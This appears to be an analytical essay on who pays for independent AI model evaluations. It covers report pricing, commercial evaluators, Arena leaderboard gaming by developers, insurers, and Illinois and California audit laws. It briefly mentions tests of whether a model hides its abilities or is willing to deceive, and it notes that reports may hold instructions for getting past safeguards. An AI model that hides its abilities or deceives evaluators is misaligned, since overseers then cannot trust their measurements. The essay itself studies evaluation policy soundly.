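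But a company can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents*. If the developer and its insurers can pay only $5 billion, the reduction in risk is worth $0.5 million to the developer. The evaluation is then worth $1.1 million to it in total, so it doesn't commission one. Liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the largest accidents, which are the focus of many frontier evaluations.

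Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm its system causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts judged that care by what the developer knew, it could be better off not knowing the risks. Courts could avoid this by asking what it should have found out, but then they would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would run, which is hard when the tests change every few months.

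Even a perfect liability rule gives a developer a reason to test and fix its model, but not necessarily to publish the results. A report describing a flaw the developer knew about is useful evidence for anyone who sues it. The public might get most of the safety benefit without ever seeing the report, while the thousand business customers would get much less than their $1.0 million.

### Whether a report is really a public good

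People often call evaluation a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and that it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. An evaluation report easily meets the first condition, but it meets the second only after publication. Until then, the evaluator can keep it secret or show it only to people who have paid and promised not to share it. So when a developer or an evaluator complains that nobody will pay for a public good, we should ask who decided to publish the report and whether it had to be published.

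Secrecy makes less difference to the safety of outsiders. If the developer reads a confidential report and fixes a dangerous flaw, all five million people are safer. Unlike the report, this reduction in risk is a public good, because nobody can withhold it from people who didn't contribute.

Publishing test questions can make them useless. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's questions and publishing its procedures have opposite effects on its validity. Outsiders need the procedures to judge whether a result is believable, but they don't need all the questions. A funder that wants the public to benefit as much as possible therefore shouldn't insist that an evaluator release everything.

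Private advice to one developer is close to an ordinary service. If a security specialist spends two weeks looking for weaknesses in a developer's systems, most of the benefit may go to the developer. The advice may also make other people safer, but the developer will buy it without a subsidy as long as its own gain covers the fee.

### What the market already supplies

A market supplies evaluations when a single buyer gains enough to cover the cost. Developers hire outside specialists to supplement their own staff, investment firms buy research from Epoch AI, and Vals AI's investors are betting that tests of industry-specific tasks will make money.

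Businesses that adopt AI also have a reason to pay for tests of their own set-ups. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. The same model might draft emails at one company and screen job applicants at another, and the second use needs much more scrutiny. A bank that tests a model inside its own fraud system learns little that anyone else can use, so free riding is less of a worry. Access is a bigger obstacle, because such tests require information from the developer that these companies rarely have.

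Repeating an existing test is also easier to finance than creating a new one. In the invented example, assessing a second model costs $850,000 because the test suite already exists. If the benefits are the same as before, the developer's $600,000 and the full $1,000 from each of 250 customers would cover it, whereas the first assessment required 900 customers to pay that much.

New tests are harder to fund. Arrow expected private companies to neglect basic research most of all, because its main use is as an input to other research and nobody can predict its value. Similarly, a new way of testing whether a model is hiding its abilities may improve dozens of later evaluations by other organisations, but few of those organisations will pay its inventors.

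Published tests for rare but very large accidents also lack a natural buyer, because most of the benefit goes to people who have no dealings with the developer. Tests that a developer would prefer nobody ran lack one too. Customers might pay for some of these tests if they knew what they would find, but they can't know that until somebody has paid for the work.

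## Deciding whether a report is given away, subsidised or sold

An evaluator spends most of the money before it has a report to sell, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Wei and Nault (2013) describe sellers of information in general this way in *Monopoly Versioning of Information Goods When Consumers Have Group Tastes*. Charging for the report shuts out some readers, as Arrow saw, but giving it away recovers none of the cost.

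Under a reader-pays arrangement, the people who want the report pay for it, much as investors once paid for credit ratings. How much of the cost they can cover depends on how the evaluator charges them.

### One price for everyone

In the invented example, a thousand business customers value the report at $1,000 each on average. Suppose 200 of them are large companies that value it at $4,000 each, and 800 are small ones that value it at $250 each. The total is still $1 million.

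If the evaluator charges $250, all 1,000 companies buy the report, which raises $250,000. If it charges $4,000, only the large companies buy, but it raises $800,000. No other single price raises more. At $4,000, though, the 800 small companies and the general public can't read the report. Even with the developer's $0.6 million, the total is $1.4 million, which is $100,000 less than the evaluation costs.

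High prices also attract imitators. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex put its New York listings on a compact disc and charged $10,000 a copy, to buyers such as the FBI and the US tax authority. *Versioning* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) recounts that the executive in charge then left to produce a rival directory covering the whole country. An evaluation is harder to recreate than a phone book, because a rival would need its own team and possibly the developer's permission. The bigger threat to an evaluator is probably a customer who forwards the file, since every large company that reads a forwarded copy instead of buying one costs the evaluator $4,000.

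### Charging some readers more than others

*Information Is a Service, Not a Product* (Ito, 2001) summarises Shapiro and Varian's advice as pricing information by its value to the customer rather than its production cost. If the evaluator could charge large companies $4,000 and small ones $250, it would raise the full $1.0 million. With the developer's $0.6 million, that would pay for the evaluation and leave $100,000 over.

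Company size is only a rough guide to what a report is worth to a buyer, since a small bank may care far more about a model's mistakes than a large retailer does. Large companies could also save $3,750 each under this arrangement by getting their copy through a small company. If 27 of the 200 did so, the spare $100,000 would be gone.

With versioning, the seller offers versions of different quality at different prices and buyers choose among them, so the seller doesn't need to work out who values the report most. An evaluator could publish a summary that everyone can read free and sell the detailed results. Suppose the summary alone gives a large company $1,500 of the report's $4,000 value. The company would then pay at most $2,500 for the detailed results. Sales to 200 large companies at that price would raise $500,000, leaving $1.0 million still to be raised, or $400,000 after the developer's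 contribution.

An evaluator that only wanted revenue wouldn't publish that summary, because it lowers sales by $300,000. Under the rule in *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?*, a monopolist profits from adding a lower-quality version if that version, sold alone, would reach a larger share of the market than the better version sold alone. If small companies value the summary at $150, its most profitable price on its own is $1,500, and only the 200 large companies would buy it. The same companies are the only buyers of the full report at its most profitable price, so the summary wouldn't reach a larger share of the market. Publishing it free benefits small companies and the public, but somebody has to cover the $300,000 in lost sales.

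The evaluator also has a reason to make the summary as uninformative as possible. If the summary were worth only $500 to a large company, the detail would sell for $3,500 and revenue would rise to $700,000. That might be harmless in a report on how well models write spreadsheets, but with a safety report, the public could read that a model passed while only paying customers learned what the tests had left out.

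### Paying to read it first

A seller can also make a cheaper version by delaying it. In notes to their book *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian describe a newsletter with 100 impatient readers, who would pay $20 to get it on Wednesday, and 1,000 patient ones, who would pay $6. Either group would pay $5 for it on Friday. The most profitable single price is $6, which raises $6,600. Selling the Wednesday edition at $20 and a Friday edition at $5 raises $7,000.

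The publisher gains $400, but the newsletter is now worth $1,000 less in total to the patient readers. Delaying a report can therefore reduce its value to readers by more than it raises in revenue. Delay makes more sense when the publisher would otherwise charge a price that permanently shut out most readers.

Suppose that waiting three months makes the report in the invented example worth $1,500 less to each of the 200 large companies. Selling early access then raises at most $300,000, and everyone can eventually read the whole report. But companies will pay only until somebody leaks it, and 200 companies are unlikely to keep it secret for three months. Early access could also be unsafe. If the report describes a serious flaw, an attacker could pay to learn about it on the first day and have three months to use it against people who can't pay.

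| Invented example | Paid by readers | Still to find after the developer's $600,000 | Who can read the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $900,000 | Everyone |
| $250 for everyone | $250,000 | $650,000 | 1,000 customers |
| $4,000 for everyone | $800,000 | $100,000 | 200 large customers |
| $4,000 or $250, by size | $1,000,000 | $0 | 1,000 customers |
| Free summary, detail at $2,500 | $500,000 | $400,000 | Everyone for the summary, 200 for the detail |
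| Early access at $1,500, free after three months | $300,000 | $600,000 | 200 at first, then everyone |

These amounts are the most each arrangement could raise, because they assume that every customer pays the full amount the report is worth to it and that nobody shares a copy.

### Subscriptions and sponsors

Copying hurts subscription sales less, because subscribers pay for new results as old ones go out of date. Artificial Analysis tries to test leading models within 24 hours of their release, so a copy of its data soon loses much of its value. The company charges individuals and small organisations $417 a month per seat, according to its pricing page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Each seat is for one person, and customers who want to redistribute the data must contact the company.

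That comes to about $5,000 a year, so 300 seats would bring in roughly the cost of the hypothetical evaluation. But those subscribers pay for data on models across the market, and few would pay that much for a single report on one model. Subscriptions suit tests that an evaluator repeats on every new model much better than a four-month investigation that may never be repeated.

With sponsorship, one payer covers the cost and everyone reads the result free, so copying does no harm. For example, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A government can also pay for a report and publish it.

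But sponsors may want something in return. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI could still test any model and publish the results. It later admitted that it hadn't explained the relationship clearly enough. A developer that can see the questions has an advantage over its rivals even if it never tries to influence a report.

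### What evaluators sell in 2026

The best-known commercial evaluators give away a ranking and sell something more detailed. Vals AI, which tests models on work in law, finance, medicine and other fields, publishes its scores and some sample questions but never releases the test set behind the scores. It licenses a separate private set of questions, larger than the public sample, to companies for their own testing, along with statistical evidence that results on this set track results on the secret test. That evidence makes the licence worth buying, but it also gives a developer that wants a higher public score a reason to optimise its model for the licensed questions.

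Vals AI has no public price list. The research firm Sacra says it negotiates contracts with both businesses and developers. Rayan Krishnan, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Series A* (2026) that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but he didn't give the starting figure. He also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited the company's results in their model cards.

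Artificial Analysis runs a free website and publishes a free edition of its quarterly report, *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025), which advertises the paid material. Large organisations can also buy custom tests of models and hardware. A founder told the podcast Latent Space that the company had two main groups of customers. Summify, which summarises interviews automatically, identifies them as businesses that are choosing AI tools, and AI companies that want private benchmarking. Artificial Analysis says that the companies it ranks can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing. This rules out the most blatant abuse, but a developer it ranks can still be a customer it doesn't want to lose.

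Arena, formerly LMArena, has grown the fastest. Visitors to its free site vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes produce a public ranking. In September 2025 it began selling more detailed evaluations, drawn from the same kind of feedback, to developers and other businesses. Buyers also get samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times, according to LMArena's *New Product*. Eight months after the launch, its chief executive announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that customers pay for what they use, so this revenue could fall faster than subscription income.

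Arena's free site also collects the votes from millions of visitors that its paid product depends on. This gives Arena a commercial reason to keep the ranking free that an evaluator relying on a few paid experts doesn't have.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded mostly by donors, but it also sells some work. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit mainly towards free research. In 2025 it did paid model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI.

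Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check answers to its collection of unsolved mathematical problems. *FrontierMath* says Epoch AI offers this access to everyone on the same terms. The problems are expensive to write, and the collection shrinks as they are solved, so users help pay for new ones. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

Developers are customers of all four organisations. A model's developer is often the keenest reader of a report on it, so an evaluator that starts charging readers may still be paid by the same developers. Its independence depends on how much of its revenue comes from them, and Arena's announcement gave no breakdown.

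These companies mostly sell tests of how useful a model is. This is consistent with Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, which argues that commercial demand supports evaluations of a narrow range of abilities and risks, while safety-focused evaluations need grants, government contracts or rules that require them. Vals AI may be a partial exception, because in August 2026 it announced a cybersecurity benchmark and other tests of frontier risks. It isn't yet clear whether customers will pay for those tests or revenue from other products will have to fund them.

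### A free ranking under commercial pressure

A good place on Arena's ranking is valuable enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite it when they launch models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that large developers had been able to skew the ranking in their favour. Its data covered two million head-to-head comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. Some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

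This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck and the developer picks the luckiest. If β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ are the measured scores of n versions, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

for each version k. As an illustration, suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten identical copies will then score about 15 points too high on average.

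Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper is less convincing on how large the advantage usually is, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a simulation, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

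Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best version for other work. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Llama 4 shows the difficulty with this, since Meta had entered a version customised to please human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

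Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain on Arena. That seems fair, because although scores on the two are highly correlated across models, the correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena's data.

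The two sides also disagree about favouritism. Singh and colleagues concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could take part if Arena had capacity. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and Arena was defending its main asset.

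Arena's paid service can't have caused the problem, because Singh and colleagues' data ends in April 2025 and the service began that September. Developers already wanted a high rank and worked with Arena to get unreleased models onto its site, and some developers now also pay Arena.

Arena has promised to treat all released models the same regardless of commercial interest. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions and receive the results privately. If a model was tested this way before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until it gets enough new votes. This deals with scores that are high by chance, but developers can still choose the version that voters prefer. Arena also publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work.

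### Insurers as payers

Insurers have a different reason to pay, because they lose money when something goes wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings for free. Insurers save money if drivers choose safer cars and manufacturers improve their designs, and public ratings encourage both much more than secret ones would.

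An insurer that covers AI failures could make testing a condition of its policy. That would create demand for evaluations, but the developer might still choose the evaluator and pay for the work. The car insurers' institute is a better model for independence because the insurers pay for the tests.

In the invented example, the evaluation reduces the chance of a $20 billion accident by one in 10,000. If insurers would have to cover $5 billion of the damage, that reduction is worth $500,000 to them. Split equally among ten insurers, it is worth $50,000 to each, so none would pay for the evaluation alone, but a joint body could collect the money. With the developer's $600,000 and the $500,000 from selling detailed results, the total would be $1.6 million, enough to pay for the evaluation even if the public summary were free.

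This depends on insurers being liable for such an accident. They could exclude it from their policies, which would be cheaper than testing for it. Car insurers also see enough crashes to check whether good ratings lead to fewer claims, but insurers can't do that for an AI disaster that has never happened. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. An insurer has some leverage, since it can refuse to cover a developer that won't allow the test.

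### Secrecy is a separate decision

Some findings should stay unpublished even if funding is available to release them for free. A report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards, which would help attackers, or describe how the developer built them, which could be a trade secret. Evaluators also have information to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods rarely consider their needs as well as the developer's. Test questions are the obvious example. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* traces the rise of private evaluators to worries that models had trained on public test questions.

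Charging for a report is a bad way to keep it secret. If the evaluator puts instructions for an attack in a $2,500 report, any attacker with $2,500 can buy them, while a small hospital that uses the model may not be able to afford the warning. The evaluator could instead give those instructions free to the developer and a few vetted organisations, and sell the ordinary business detail to anyone. It can also charge a sponsor the full cost of a report that everyone may read.

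An evaluator can check whether it is withholding a passage for safety or to raise money by asking whether it would still withhold it if a donor offered to pay the whole $1.5 million. It would probably still withhold the attack instructions. It would have no reason to withhold a table of the model's mistakes on invoices, so keeping that table out of the free version serves only to raise money. An evaluator that leaves out dangerous material can still publish its conclusion and state what kind of evidence is missing.

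## What laws and pledges already say about payment

Developers and evaluators can't always choose whether to sell a report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish the reports of their annual audits, so nobody will need to buy them. Other laws, bills and pledges affect who may carry out an evaluation, how often a developer needs one and who can pay for it.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? |
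|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year for large developers | The developer | The developer may pay | The public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Law, state criteria due by 2028 | No | The client; the state designates qualified evaluators | The assessed party may pay | No duty to publish |
| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from 2029 | No | The client, from a state register | The assessed party may pay | The assessed party |
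| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, pilot scheme | No | The state approves up to five evaluators | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | The Commerce Department licenses evaluators | – | – |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | A federal AI centre licenses evaluators | – | – |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Not under the Act itself; usually under the Code | The developer, or the Commission for its own checks | No dedicated fund | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
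| Pledges of September 2026 | Voluntary | Promised, not required | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | No common rule | Depends on the agreement |

The entries for Connecticut and Congress come from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Its comparison of the legislation covers status, supervising agencies and types of risk. The entries have dashes for payment and publication because the comparison does not cover them.

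Most of these texts require evaluations or license the organisations that carry them out. Illinois and California will also collect money, but only to run their own schemes. Neither state has created a fund that pays evaluators.

### Illinois requires an audit and lets the developer pay

Illinois adopted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after those of California and New York. Unlike the other two, it requires an outside audit.

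The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Because the developer hires the auditor, it also chooses which one. It may pay the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

Because the Act uses "may" rather than "shall", a donor-funded evaluator could do the audit for free. Several developers could also pay into a common fund and agree to hire whichever auditors the fund picked. The Act allows both arrangements but doesn't require or encourage either.

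The Illinois Act's audit rules forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". The next sentence allows payment, so the audit fee itself can't be a forbidden interest, but an auditor's shares in the developer almost certainly would be. *Key Institutional Considerations* quotes Illinois as requiring auditors to be "financially independent", but that phrase doesn't appear in the audit rules.

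Other cases are harder because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Suppose a consulting firm earns $20 million a year from a developer for unrelated work and $1.5 million for the audit. The firm owns no part of the developer, but it could lose far more than its audit fee by upsetting the client. A court might count the unrelated contracts as a financial interest, or it might limit the term to ownership and similar stakes.

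The audit is also limited to whether the developer has complied with the Act, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting on new models. The developer has to describe in the framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but the Act sets no minimum for that involvement. The auditor can check that any outside tests the developer promised in its framework, such as tests for biological weapons risks, took place. But if the developer promised very little, the auditor can find full compliance even when no one outside the company has tested the model.

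The Illinois law ensures that someone pays for compliance audits, but not necessarily for model tests like those in the hypothetical $1.5 million evaluation.

### What happens if a developer skips the audit

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $1.5 million and the state treated a missing audit as a single violation, a developer would save at least $500,000 by skipping its first audit. Skipping two could bring $4 million in fines, $1 million more than the audits would cost.

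A compliance audit may well cost less than $1.5 million, and a well-known company would also damage its reputation by openly refusing one. The Act applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1.5 million is less than 0.3% of their revenue. Most of them can probably afford an audit easily, but their high revenue also makes the fines a weak threat.

### Illinois already has a levy, but not for audits

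From 2027, each large developer will also pay the state "its pro rata share of the cost of administration of this Act". This levy, a compulsory contribution set by a rule, covers the state's cost of running the scheme, and none of it goes to the auditor.

The state could pay for audits the same way. Suppose administration costs $3 million a year, split equally among six developers at $500,000 each. If each developer also hires its own auditor for $1.5 million, it spends $2 million in total. If the state instead raised each developer's levy to $2 million and hired the auditors itself, each developer would spend the same amount but would no longer choose its auditor.

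But the change would require the state to decide how much each audit should cost, and a developer might object to paying for an expensive audit of a rival. The Act also doesn't explain how to calculate a "pro rata" share. Equal shares and shares based on revenue would produce very different bills, and the difference would matter much more if the levy covered audits as well as office costs.

### Who can read an Illinois audit

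The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

This rules out most sales to readers, though a bank might still pay for a private briefing if the developer allowed one. The developer also makes the redactions, so it decides first whether a passage that embarrasses it is a trade secret.

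Even state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. The Act also exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes get one.

### California approves evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on evaluators. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

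Under the enacted text of *SB 813* (2026), as posted on GovBuddy, an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates". As in Illinois, the payment can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any company "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit".

The "market rates" condition might stop a developer from overpaying a friendly evaluator, but it will be hard to apply while there are only a few dozen evaluators and most of them don't publish prices. It also doesn't address an evaluator that charges every client a normal price but gets nearly all its income from one of them. The state has to consider whether an IVO is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which doesn't include financial dependence. A separate criterion is whether the IVO ensures that financial relationships don't affect its judgement, so the state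 could still turn down an evaluator with one dominant client.

Each IVO will have to tell the state and the legislature every year about changes in its funding that could affect its independence. These reports could reveal some dependence that outsiders currently can't see. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the results of individual evaluations.

AB 1405 is stricter about relationships outside the audit. The version on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars an auditor with any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a prohibited interest. The consulting firm with $20 million of other work would find it harder to qualify here than in Illinois, because business relationships count. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the rule by following their profession's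 standards.

From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Covered audits examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of the longest task a model can complete probably doesn't count. Auditors will pay the state an annual fee, which can't exceed the cost of running the scheme, and will presumably pass some of that cost on to their clients. They must give their reports to the companies they audit, but the law doesn't require those companies to publish them.

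### Legal protection as a reason to pay

A state can also give developers a reason to buy evaluations without requiring or funding them. An early version of SB 813, summarised on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Anyone suing over harm the model caused would have had to prove otherwise.

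In the invented example, if a certificate saved the developer $1 million in expected legal costs, the evaluation would be worth $1.6 million to the developer instead of $0.6 million, so it would willingly pay the $1.5 million. But the certificate would save it that money whether or not the tests were any good, so the developer would have a reason to look for the evaluator most likely to pass it.

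The legislature dropped this presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a state-identified standard is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. That gives developers less reason to buy an evaluation than the presumption would have, but also less reason to look for a lenient one. Connecticut's pilot also offers verified companies some "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*.

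### The federal proposals and the EU

The two federal proposals would require assessments more often than Illinois does. At the invented prices, a developer that needed two assessments a year would pay $2.35 million in the first year ($1.5 million for the first assessment and $850,000 for the second) and $1.7 million a year after that, for as long as the test suite stayed useful.

Neither proposal was law in October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act was a bill in Congress, and the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license the evaluators, who would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The immunity could make evaluation cheaper, since evaluators would need less insurance, but people harmed by a careless evaluation would have less chance of compensation.

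Licensing evaluators narrows a developer's choice but may not remove it. If a regulator licensed five evaluators and let developers pick among them, a developer could still choose the most lenient. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would license only organisations that are independent of the AI industry. If that meant taking no money from developers, the licensed evaluators would need donors, readers or a government to pay them.

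European law mostly relies on developers to examine their own models. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws that require developers to assess and disclose risks. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but developers can use their own staff. Article 92 also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, presumably with public money.

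The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes further. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or a search finds nobody suitable. The second exception makes the lack of funding more serious, because if too few evaluators can afford to stay in business, a signatory may honestly report that it couldn't find one.

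### What the companies have promised

The public pledges of September 2026 are more about access than money. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then matched the promise. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the promised access as "employee-like". Neither these promises nor the White House accord of 29 September settled how evaluators would cover their costs.

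Anthropic has been the most explicit about payment. In the long term, it prefers pooled or government funding. That is reasonable, but it also suits the company, because a pooled fund would make its rivals share the cost and government funding would move the cost to taxpayers. Anthropic would probably have to give up some control over who evaluates it, though. Its statement doesn't oblige other developers to contribute, and those that stayed out could still benefit if evaluations made the public trust AI companies more.

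### Why the developer pays by default

When a law requires a company to do something and provides no money for it, the company normally pays. A developer that has to undergo an annual audit therefore hires and pays the auditor, unless a donor or another body offers to cover the cost.

Leaving each developer to pay for its own audit is the easiest arrangement for a legislature to enact. Lawmakers can order an audit without deciding how much each developer contributes, who chooses the evaluators or what happens when the money runs out, all of which a fund would need rules for. This arrangement also puts the cost on the company whose product creates the risk, which many people would consider fair.

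Whoever pays for an evaluation usually also chooses the evaluator. A law could separate the two by making the developer pay an auditor that the state selects. Illinois didn't do this, and California's laws also leave the choice to the client. Their ban on payment that depends on the result prevents the crudest kind of influence, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire someone else next year.

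The Illinois arrangement may not last. The Act lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent, if they include outside audits at least as strict. The draft Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws altogether. If Congress passed an audit law that set its own method of payment, it could replace the Illinois default, possibly before the first audits in 2028.

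## When the developer hires and pays the evaluator

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its auditor, and most paid evaluations of AI systems already work this way. This creates a conflict of interest, because the evaluator's client is the company it is judging. But bond ratings and car-part testing have used the same arrangement for decades, partly for good reasons.

### Why let the developer pay

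The developer creates the risk, and charging the five million people in the invented example who never use the model would be odd. The developer also gains more from the report than any other single party.

A developer's payments also rise with the amount of testing, while a donor's budget doesn't rise just because a company releases more models. A developer that releases four models in a year, all tested with the same suite, would pay $1.5 million for the first and $850,000 for each of the others, or $4.05 million in total.

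Direct payment is also faster, since a developer can sign a contract this month without waiting for a law or a fund. The contract can also set the terms of the evaluator's access to an unreleased model. For instance, an evaluator could insist on 20 business days of testing as a condition of taking the job.

The fairness argument supports using the developer's money, but not letting the developer choose the evaluator. The arguments from speed and access do support a direct contract between the two, at least until somebody builds an alternative.

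### How a client can influence a report without asking

Suppose an evaluator earns $6 million a year and half of it comes from one developer. If that developer leaves, the evaluator loses $3 million a year, enough to employ six people if each costs $450,000. The developer doesn't have to threaten to leave, because the evaluator's managers can calculate this loss themselves.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many AI evaluators are small enough for payment by a developer to be a real danger to their independence. It compares them to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also lists ties that don't appear in an evaluator's invoices. Staff who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet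 sell, and others may hope to work there next.

An evaluator that wants to please a client can usually do so without lying, by stopping tests a little early or describing a weakness in milder words. Epoch AI's repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra showed that a larger budget can reveal abilities that a smaller one misses, so an evaluator can make a model look less capable by spending less.

The developer can also influence what the public reads by looking for a lenient evaluator or by publishing only the results it likes. Bond issuers (the companies or banks that sell bonds) long did both with credit rating agencies. An issuer typically paid an agency only if the agency published the rating, so it could see a disappointing rating and reject it without paying. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes a president of Moody's who acknowledged, "There is a lot of rating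 shopping that goes on."

### Shopping works even when every evaluator is honest

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the large upward bias appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp attributed this change to the growing complexity of the assets being rated. In their theory, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but forecasts differ more when an asset is hard to value, so an issuer gains more by collecting several and showing investors the most favorable one.

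In a hypothetical case, a model's true safety score is 50, but an honest evaluator is equally likely to measure 60 or 40. Each point on the published score brings the developer $200,000 in sales. If the first evaluator reports 60, the developer publishes it. If the first reports 40, the developer can hire a second for $1.5 million, with an even chance of getting a 60. The second evaluation would raise the published score by an average of 10 points, worth $2 million in sales, so the developer pays for it. The published score will therefore average 55, even though the evaluators report honestly.

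Now suppose the tests are more precise, and evaluators measure either 52 or 48. A second opinion after a bad result gains only 2 points on average, worth $400,000, so the developer doesn't seek one. Developers have more reason to shop for a favorable evaluator when measurements are less precise. This is a problem for AI, where evaluators still disagree about how to measure traits such as a model's willingness to deceive.

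Customers who understood all this would subtract five points from the developer's published score. The score misleads readers who assume the published evaluation was the only one.

### When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

Rating agencies used to answer such worries by pointing to their reputations. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises their argument that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it.

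Bolton and colleagues worked out when that is true. In their theory, an agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and it earns its fee only if it reports "good", because no issuer would pay to publish a bad rating. If the agency calls a bad investment good and the investment then fails, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

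F > e × p × R,

where F is the fee, e is the probability that the agency's private bad finding is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment fails, and R is the future profit the agency loses if investors catch it.

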